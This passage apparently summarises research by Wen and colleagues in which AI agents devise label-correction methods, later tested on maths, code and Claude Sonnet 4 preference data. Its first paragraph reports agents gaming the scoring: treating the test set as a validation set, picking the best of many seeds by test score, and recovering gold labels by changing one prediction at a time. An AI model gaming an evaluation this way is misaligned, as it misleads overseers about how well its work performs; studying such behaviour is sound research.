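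The agents could have their predictions scored against gold labels as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore served as a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and built on the best-scoring one. Others worked out individual gold labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was very low, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. A developer without gold labels couldn't have found these methods in the same way, or known that half was a good share to keep.

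A method could still be useful on new tasks if its settings carried over. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct. They kept the methods fixed but let the settings change, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original settings would have worked. The agents' best method improved results on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the judgements the student made before training, which were much weaker there.

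Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4 with preference data about helpfulness. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method needs the untrained student to clearly prefer one response to the other, and the preferences they measured were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and they think letting it reason first might give a stronger signal.
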